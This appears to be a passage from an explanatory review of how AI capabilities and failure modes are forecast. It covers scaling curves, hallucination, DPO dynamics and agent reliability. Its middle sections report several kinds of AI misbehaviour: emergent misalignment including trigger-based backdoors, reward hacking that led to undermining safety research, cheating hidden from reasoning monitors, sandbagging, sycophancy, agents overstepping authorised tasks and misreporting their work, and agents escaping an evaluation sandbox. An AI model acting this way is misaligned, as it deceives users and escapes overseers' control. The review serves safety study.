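NeuNeu also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest model in its training data had about 1 billion. It predicted scores on 13 tasks left out of its training more accurately than logistic curves fitted to those tasks. It predicts a range as well as a single number, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

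Researchers chose the logistic curve because scores tend to start near chance and level off, a pattern they could describe without knowing how networks learn. Both methods fit past data, so the success of the more flexible one doesn't show that theory is unnecessary. Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the improvement to the flexible predictor and its use of earlier scores, and only 10% to the token probabilities. A run's early scores seem to predict its later scores better than its loss does.

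NeuNeu also solves an easier problem than the one a planner usually faces. It needs the first part of a run, whereas someone choosing between two designs wants a forecast before training either. In these tests, it only had to look ahead to five times as much training. The 66 tasks also all have answers that are either right or wrong, so the result may not carry over to essays or long programs. And since NeuNeu gives no reasons for its forecasts, nobody can tell in advance whether a new kind of training data would make the past runs a bad guide. A theory would be most valuable in those cases.

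### Curves for reinforcement learning

RL can improve a pretrained model a great deal, so a forecast that stops at the end of pretraining may be far too low. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a saturating curve to the share of problems that a model solves during RL:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. The model has made half its possible gain when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how quickly it improves around that point.

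They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one chip. The run stayed close to the curve as it continued to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000, and it again matched the run well. The ceilings from three repeated runs agreed to within about 0.02.

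The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one early version of the recipe, calculating the final layer in 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The researchers also found that a method that performs better early in training can have a lower ceiling.

It is hard to measure a ceiling without getting close to it. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. A simpler formula, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, can match this curve almost perfectly over a fairly wide range:

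| GPU-hours | Saturating curve | Constant gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 86.1% |

Someone with results only up to 20,000 GPU-hours could not tell which formula was right, and the formulas' forecasts for a million GPU-hours differ by 26 points.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs. The formulas looked much alike over those steps, so the fits gave little reason to choose one over the other. They then continued the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice as much compute. The run trained only on mathematics kept improving at a roughly constant rate, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off,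 as the saturating curve predicts.

Refitting the curve does not remove this doubt. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which applies the saturating curve to theorem proving, dropping a random half of the data points changed the ceiling by only 1.1%. But a stable fit can still be wrong about compute levels that nobody has reached, and the researchers note that they cannot observe the true ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses the constant-gain formula for this reason. In its chess experiments, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, so forecasts of pretraining loss can also help predict scores after RL. A language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern.

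A different measure may allow longer forecasts. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces an agent's average score, which changed too irregularly to extrapolate, with an Elo rating, as used in chess. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, and forecasts held for up to 100 times more compute. However, an Elo rating measures relative strength, so forecasting it does not reveal which tasks an agent will be able to do.

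### What RL curves leave open about new tasks

Khatri and colleagues measured the share of problems the model solved out of 1,000 held back from the training set. These came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on other tests rose as well, but the researchers leave open how well such gains carry over. In runs with small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving while those on the held-back problems kept rising, so a correct forecast for the held-back problems would have been wrong for the other tests.

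The curves of Cheng and colleagues predicted scores well in mathematics but less reliably in coding and planning. On many tests outside mathematics, the same mathematics training also had opposite effects on two models, Qwen and Google's Gemma.

They explain this with a simplified theory in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely. Performance on a new task improves if those strategies also work there, and falls if the task needs a strategy that has become rare. They also use this theory to show that the saturating curve and the constant-gain formula are both good approximations over a limited range of compute, which helps explain why both fit so well.

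This is a plausible mechanism of learning, and it predicts that RL can make a model worse at some tasks. But to use it to forecast a particular score, a developer would need to know which strategies the task requires and how the model relates the task to the training problems. Nobody knows how to determine either for a large language model.

### Forecasts by people

People also forecast benchmark scores by judgement. A panel organised by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems.

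A score on one of the benchmark's problem sets may not hold on later sets, because newer problems may be harder and are less likely to have been in a model's training data. The 33% is therefore good evidence that the panel was too cautious, but only a rough measure of how far off the forecast was. One question is also too few to judge a panel by.

Better theory would remove only part of such errors. The panel had to guess what the training would achieve, but also how much compute developers would use and what data they would train on.

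## Foreseeing failure modes and unwanted behaviour

A benchmark forecast predicts the share of questions a model will answer correctly, but not what the model will do the rest of the time, such as inventing an answer or taking an action nobody asked for. Researchers predicted some of these failure modes from the training objective before testing for them. Others surprised nearly everyone, and researchers discovered some only after the model was finished.

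### Correct answers that look unlikely

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues started from what pretraining rewards, which is giving high probability to common text. They predicted that a model would make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

probability of an answer ∝ how common it is as text × how well it fits the question

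A coded sentence has only one correct decoding. A model that decoded perfectly would give every other answer a fit of zero, however common that answer was. But a model that decodes imperfectly cannot rule out near misses. Suppose the correct answer is "he parked the cat outside", and it fits the code 20 times better than "he parked the car outside". If the sentence about the car is 100 times as common as the correct one, the model will favour the wrong answer by 5 to 1.

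McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The team later tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with RL to reason before answering. It did much better, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for likely answers to 47% for unlikely ones.

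The prediction held after a large change in training method, which is good evidence for the argument. But the prediction gives only the direction of the effect. Nobody could have calculated the 51% or the 13% from it without knowing how imperfectly the network decodes.

### Confident errors

Language models had been making up facts for years before Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues derived a minimum rate for this error in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Their derivation compares producing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is correct.

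Suppose a question has E plausible wrong answers. We can use the model to judge answers by accepting any answer to which it assigns a probability above 1/E. We then test this method on an equal mix of correct answers and randomly chosen wrong ones.

If the judge accepts a share f of the wrong answers, there are f × E of them. Each has a probability above 1/E, so the model produces one of them at least a share f of the time. If the judge rejects a share m of the correct answers, a calibrated model puts about m of its probability on answers below the threshold. The correct answers can absorb very little of that, because they are few and each gets at most 1/E. The rest goes to wrong answers. Adding the two gives

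model's error rate ≥ f + m − small corrections

The judge's error rate is (f + m)/2, so the model is wrong at least about twice as often as the judge. A model is calibrated in this sense if it gives the accepted answers the same total probability as they have in the source of the training text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

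We can check the formula on a birthday the model has no information about. There are 364 wrong dates, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. Because 1/365 is below 1/364, the judge rejects every date, so f is 0 and m is 1. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate a pretrained model's minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which developers can count. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new.

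This argument came after the failure it explains, so it is less of a forecast than McCoy's. But it makes a new prediction about which errors to expect, since it implies a high minimum error rate for obscure birthdays and a minimum near zero for spelling. A model would avoid these errors if it replied "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, and later training could teach it to do this.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not happened because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each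 wrong answer. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

When OpenAI published the paper, it gave an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone puts the older model first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

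Neither argument depends on how the network works inside, but both assume that training produces behaviour fairly close to what its objective rewards. They are therefore most useful for predicting failures that the objective encourages.

### How training on one answer changes others

Preference training sometimes makes both answers in a pair less likely, even the better one, which developers expect to become more likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, 2025) uses the update rule to explain much of this effect.

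They follow a single training step on one question and calculate how it changes the log-probabilities of the possible answers to another:

change ≈ −η × A × K × G

G is the difference between the model's probabilities on the training example and the target probabilities. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a change on the training example carries over to the other question. A accounts for probabilities having to add up to 1, so raising the probability of one answer lowers that of others. The formula explains why fine-tuning on one answer also makes its paraphrases more likely, since K is large for them, and why a model can start using phrases from the answer to one question when it replies to a different one.

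Preference training adds steps that push an answer down, and these have a side effect. Pushing one option down raises the logits, or scores, of all the others, each in proportion to its current probability. The table shows one such step, with the step size set to 1 to make the effect visible:

| Option | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68% | 44% |
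| B | 30% | 25% | 44% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

When the step pushes down D, which was already unlikely, the scores of A, B and C rise by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09. A's score rises so much more than the others that B and C lose probability, although nothing in the training data counted against them. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. When the step pushes down A instead, every other option gains probability.

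In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training, the loss depends only on how much the gap in log-probability between the better and worse answers has grown compared with the starting model. If the better answer's log-probability falls from −100 to −110 and the worse one's falls from −105 to −130, the gap widens from 5 to 20. The loss falls, even though the better answer has become about 22,000 times less likely.

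DPO also pushes the better answer up. If the answers were single words with independent scores, this would be enough to make the better one more likely. But longer answers diverge after a few words, and the model then predicts each answer's next word in a different context. These contexts are still similar, so K is large, and the downward push on the worse answer spreads to the better one. If a person or another model wrote both answers, the better one may contain many words to which the model being trained gives low probability. Like B and C in the table, these words lose probability to whatever the model was already likely to write. Ren and Sutherland connect this with models starting to repeat simple phrases after long preference training.

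The counterintuitive remedy is to fine-tune the model on the bad answers as well as the good ones before DPO, so that the bad answers are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. Other language models, used as judges, preferred the resulting model's answers more than half the time. The explanation is more valuable for having led to this unexpected remedy than if it had only fitted the curves.

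In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Noam Razin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but the effect lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many training pairs, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals, and the probability they lost went to compliant answers. The researchers could identify the most harmful pairs in advance from how similarly the model represented the two answers, and removing those pairs reduced the damage.

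A developer can therefore foresee this failure, but only after measuring both K and the similarity between answers on the starting model.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. When they then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming, some of its replies were hostile to humanity or gave harmful advice. Neither the objective nor the theory of fine-tuning had led anyone to expect this failure.

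The fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for the main test, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance. An open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave them about 5% of the time on the main questions.

Three controls narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code gave no hostile answers, so programming exercises alone did not cause the hostility. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code also gave none when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A third set of models, fine-tuned on examples of compliance with harmful requests, complied with more such requests than the insecure-code models did, but were much less likely to give hostile answers to ordinary questions. So fine-tuning on insecure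 code had not simply removed GPT-4o's safeguards. The hostility seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote them.

The team also trained models on examples in which the code was insecure only when the request contained a particular phrase. These models often gave hostile answers when the phrase was present but normal answers otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

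Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, who studied the effect later in 2025, write that a survey of experts before publication showed the result to be highly unexpected. The version that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in newer models. It also reports the effect in a pretrained model without assistant training, which counts against the idea that the fine-tuning merely undid that training.

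Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters, using datasets of bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Small, cheap experiments could therefore have revealed it years earlier, but nobody ran them because no theory gave a reason to.

### Explanations from inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers led by Miles Wang and Tom Dupré la Tour looked for the cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. The feature that best separated hostile models from normal ones was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Turning it up in the original model produced hostile answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned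 model reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored normal answers.

This suggests that pretraining had already built a mechanism for imitating such characters, and that training on insecure code strengthened it. The explanation fits Betley's controls, because writing insecure code for a security class does not imply a bad character.

It does not explain why fine-tuning changed the whole character when it could have taught the model only to write bad code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced this narrower change by penalising any change in behaviour outside the subject of the training data. But the narrow change needed larger weight updates to reach the same loss, and the model drifted back to the general change when they removed the penalty and continued training. This resembles modular addition, where the general algorithm also needs smaller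 weights than memorisation. For a new dataset, a developer would still have to train both versions to find out which is easier to learn.

Monte MacDiarmid of Anthropic and colleagues tested the explanation on RL in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Once the model learned to cheat, it also scored worse on tests of other unwanted behaviour, and in one test it tried to undermine safety research about 12% of the time. If the harm comes from what cheating implies about the assistant, permission to cheat should remove most of it. When the team changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated as much as before, but the other unwanted behaviour fell by 75–90%.

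### Looking for trouble before training

Knowledge of a learned mechanism can also give a warning before fine-tuning begins. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues had a model write answers that showed a named trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), and answers that did not. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity for the second group from its average for the first. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to the trait.

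To screen a dataset, they measured how far its answers lay along this direction and subtracted the same measurement for the model's own answers to the same questions. A large positive difference predicted that fine-tuning on the dataset would strengthen the trait. The method worked for whole datasets and for single examples, and it flagged some examples that another language model, prompted to detect the trait, did not.

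This forecasts behaviour without a theory of learning. It needs a list of traits to look for, although a general trait such as malice might have been enough to catch Betley's insecure code. RL presents a more basic difficulty, because a developer can screen the problems and the grading beforehand but not the attempts the model will write during the run.

Tools of this kind are better established for examining existing models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could exchange messages with the model but had no access to its weights or training data. The organisers had built the flaw themselves, so the exercise is weaker evidence of how often auditors would find a flaw that arose by accident.

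The need for such tools is growing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information there. It could also deliberately perform badly and avoid detection when testers told it to. The tests were artificial, the model was following instructions, and OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text. Even so, the company concludes that auditors need methods that do not rely on reading a model's reasoning.

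### The sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o agree with users too easily and praise their ideas almost regardless of merit, and withdrew it within days. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

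A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while a reward based on user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 1.25 to 1.15. If a second signal with the same scores and weight is added, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.6 to 1.5. Testing each signal separately with the main reward would miss this problem, because the honest answer still scores higher when only one is added.

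The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, and public use exposed the problem.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had shown that human raters, and the reward models trained on their ratings, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Anyone who knew that work could have predicted that rewarding approval would encourage flattery. To predict that this particular update would make the model too sycophantic, OpenAI would have needed to know how the rewards would combine over a full training run. Testing for sycophancy would have been much easier, and the company said it would add such a test.

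### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's tests did catch the problem in September 2026, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model reported what it had done less accurately than GPT-6 Astra and was more likely to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

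In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be better still. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but planners rarely have more to go on when each release changes the training recipe.

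Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between persistence and staying within permitted limits. Training that rewards finishing tasks could also reward pushing past restrictions, so the same training may have produced both behaviours. This is a guess, and OpenAI said at the time that it still had to investigate the cause.

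*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further RL. This suggests that OpenAI suspected the later training more than the pretraining. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026), but a successor can pass the tests without anyone having learned why the earlier model failed them.

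### Safety cases for training

Testing a finished model protects its users, but it comes too late to prevent harm during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, the day it announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The document argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run.

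Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. An aircraft designer can calculate the load at which a wing will break before anyone builds it, but nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a training run that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

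The guidelines begin with the training problems and the grading. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should have both AI agents and people review the datasets, and should adjust the graders to penalise cheating. Current knowledge supports this advice well. MacDiarmid's experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can make it behave badly in other situations, and a review can remove the loopholes that reviewers recognise. However, a review cannot show that no loopholes remain, because a model that improves during training may find some that the reviewers missed.

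A second recommendation, supported by direct evidence, is to keep the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automated graders. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that when they penalised a model for writing down an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the intention down. A developer can follow this rule without forecasting anything, and can prove compliance from the training code.

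Evidence about the model's own behaviour is much harder to supply. The guidelines call for alignment tests, worst-case stress tests, an analysis of earlier runs, and limits on how often the model may recognise that it is being tested before the run has to stop. These tests measure the model's behaviour at that point, but the safety case has to cover its behaviour after more RL. Analysing earlier runs helps if the trend continues, but the trend did not continue between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

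A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than it would in use. Interpretability can help a little in estimating the difference. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with recognising a test, unwanted behaviour became more common in some of the tests. If the researchers found the right features, the increase gives a rough idea of how far test results might understate unwanted behaviour in use.

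Smaller runs might give earlier warning. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Engineers also use smaller runs to forecast loss, but loss follows an empirical law that they have checked across many model sizes. Nobody has established a comparable law for deception or for exceeding instructions. Emergent misalignment appears in very small models, so small runs can reveal some failures, but they would not reveal a failure that requires more ability than the small model has.

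The remaining technical safeguards are containment and monitoring, which depend least on predicting what the model will try to do. OpenAI recommends stronger sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), tamper-proof records of what agents do, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access because it cannot yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm during research. The company also has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers. This is a good test against present abilities, but the training run is meant to produce a model with greater ones, so the argument for containment still depends on a forecast of what that model will be able to do.

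The guidelines also cover decisions by people. Staff should write down in advance how a run might go wrong, senior leaders should approve it, and the developer should state which risks remain. After an incident, investigators should look for the root cause. thezvi thinks carrying out the whole list would be a great improvement but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of listing risks one by one, and he would count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

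His worry about lists applies directly to emergent misalignment. A careful developer writing a safety case in 2024 would have had no reason to list hostile answers as a risk of fine-tuning on insecure code. The case could have been honest and complete by the standards of the time and still have missed this failure. Simon and colleagues include rigorous foundations for safety work among the goals of their theory. To support a safety case, such a theory would have to show which changes in behaviour a given set of rewards can produce, including ones that nobody has thought to test for.

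## Estimating how reliable the model will be in use

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, often with only one attempt at each. Before handing work to a model, people also need to know whether it will complete the same task repeatedly, whether it will still succeed when the request is worded differently, and how much damage its failures could do. These questions matter most for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a company's database.

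### Measuring more than the average

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of completing each task. If an agent must complete a task five times in a row to pass it, the first agent passes 80% of the tasks, but the second passes 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does.

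Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn such differences into separate scores. For consistency, they run each task several times and average the following quantity over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. For robustness, they divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 72% gives 0.9. They also compare the agent's stated confidence with its results. Their safety score covers both how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are:

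safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5 on a scale up to 1, scores 0.98 for safety. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging it with the other measures could hide rare disasters.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If an agent fails on 5% of tasks and each failure costs $10, its failures cost an average of 50 cents per task. If another agent fails on only one task in 10,000, but each failure deletes a database that costs $100,000 to restore, the average is $10 per task.

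### What repeated runs have found

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the tools fail.

Over these two years, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed in another run, even when the researchers switched off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request, whereas one would expect the opposite from a person. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence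 was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, though, their stated confidence had become no more useful for separating wrong answers from right ones.

The way consistency is scored may account for part of the slow progress. When an agent's success rate on a task improves from 10% to 50%, its consistency score drops from 0.64 to 0, and an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But a low score does reflect a real problem for users, who cannot rely on an agent that succeeds half the time unless they check its work.

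### What a clean test record proves

If an agent completes 300 independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing the same. At the same confidence level, n trials without a failure limit the rate to about 3/n, so showing that an agent fails no more than once in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. An agent that deletes a database in one of every 10,000 tasks would have a 97% chance of completing a 300-trial test without deleting any.

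The trials must be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task usually are not. METR, a research non-profit, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a tester reaches 300 trials by running 30 tasks ten times each. If the outcome depends only on the task, the tester has just 30 independent results, and a perfect record puts an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. The tester needs more tasks to lower that bound.

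The trials must also be a fair sample of what people will ask the agent to do, which is harder to achieve. Suppose the test left out a kind of request that makes up 10% of real use. A perfect record on the other 90% puts no limit on failures among the missing kind, so the overall failure rate could be almost 11%. Even after a million more trials drawn from that 90%, it could still be as high as 10%.

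Testers cannot try every request, so they have to judge which differences between requests matter. They can do this if they understand the mechanism the model has learned. In the small transformer that learned modular addition, the rotation algorithm explains why the network gets pairs right that it never saw in training. Nobody has a comparable explanation for how an agent handles refund requests. The rewording experiments show that testers cannot safely treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same test.

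### A constant rate of failure

A simple law of failure would let testers extrapolate, at least from short tasks to long ones. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A long task has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of the task, success falls with task length in the way that radioactive atoms decay:

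success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls the agent's 50% time horizon. At an 80% success rate, t = 0.32h, so the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% time horizon.

METR's December 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 do not fit Ord's formula. The statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives the model's 50% length as 4 hours 49 minutes. The formula then predicts an 80% length of 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% length ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and even the lower end implies an 80% length of 35 minutes. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% lengths were already four to six times shorter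 than the 50% lengths, while the formula predicts a factor of about three.

### How much comes from the curve

METR does not find the 80% length by looking for tasks on which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. It fits a curve to the results on all the tasks and reads both lengths from it:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. On this curve, the 80% length (the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time) is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The Opus 4.5 figures correspond to a slope of about 0.58, while an 80% length of 0.32h would require a slope of 1.22.

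METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains why the fitted slope may be too shallow. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even these. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% length and raises the 50% length. Until March 2026, METR's software also penalised steep slopes by mistake, which lowered the 80% lengths further. The figures for Opus 4.5 date from before the correction.

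Newer data for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much these choices matter. METR tried changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. It also estimated what the lengths would be without the errors in its human task times, which are large because people's speeds vary and experts had to estimate some of the times. The third column applies Ord's formula to the 50% length in each row:

| Method, Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% length | 80% length predicted by Ord's formula | 80% length from METR's fit |
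|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h | about 2 h 54 min | just over 2 h |
| Corrected for errors in task times | 7 h 38 min | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Also using one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 30 min |

The prediction is more than three times as long as it should be with the standard fit, but less than twice as long with the others. So the curve fitting probably causes much of the mismatch, though not all. But the corrections are very uncertain, and results from newer models won't settle the question soon, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

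The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 is also poorly suited to testing any theory. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks taking two minutes. So within that range, a slight change in a model's success rate can greatly change its 80% length.

### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

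Ord withdrew his proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which lets the risk of failure rise or fall during a task, and found that the risk fell for every model. With a typical value for the curve's extra parameter, the 80% length is 0.15 times the 50% length, which would give Opus 4.5 an 80% length of about 44 minutes.

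But a curve of this shape can appear even if the risk never changes during any task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a 50% length of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a 50% length of 20 hours. The risk per minute is constant within each task. Over all tasks, the 50% length is about 3 hours 14 minutes and the 80% length is about 41 minutes, a ratio of only 0.21. This happens because the hard tasks produce most of the early failures, so the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones.

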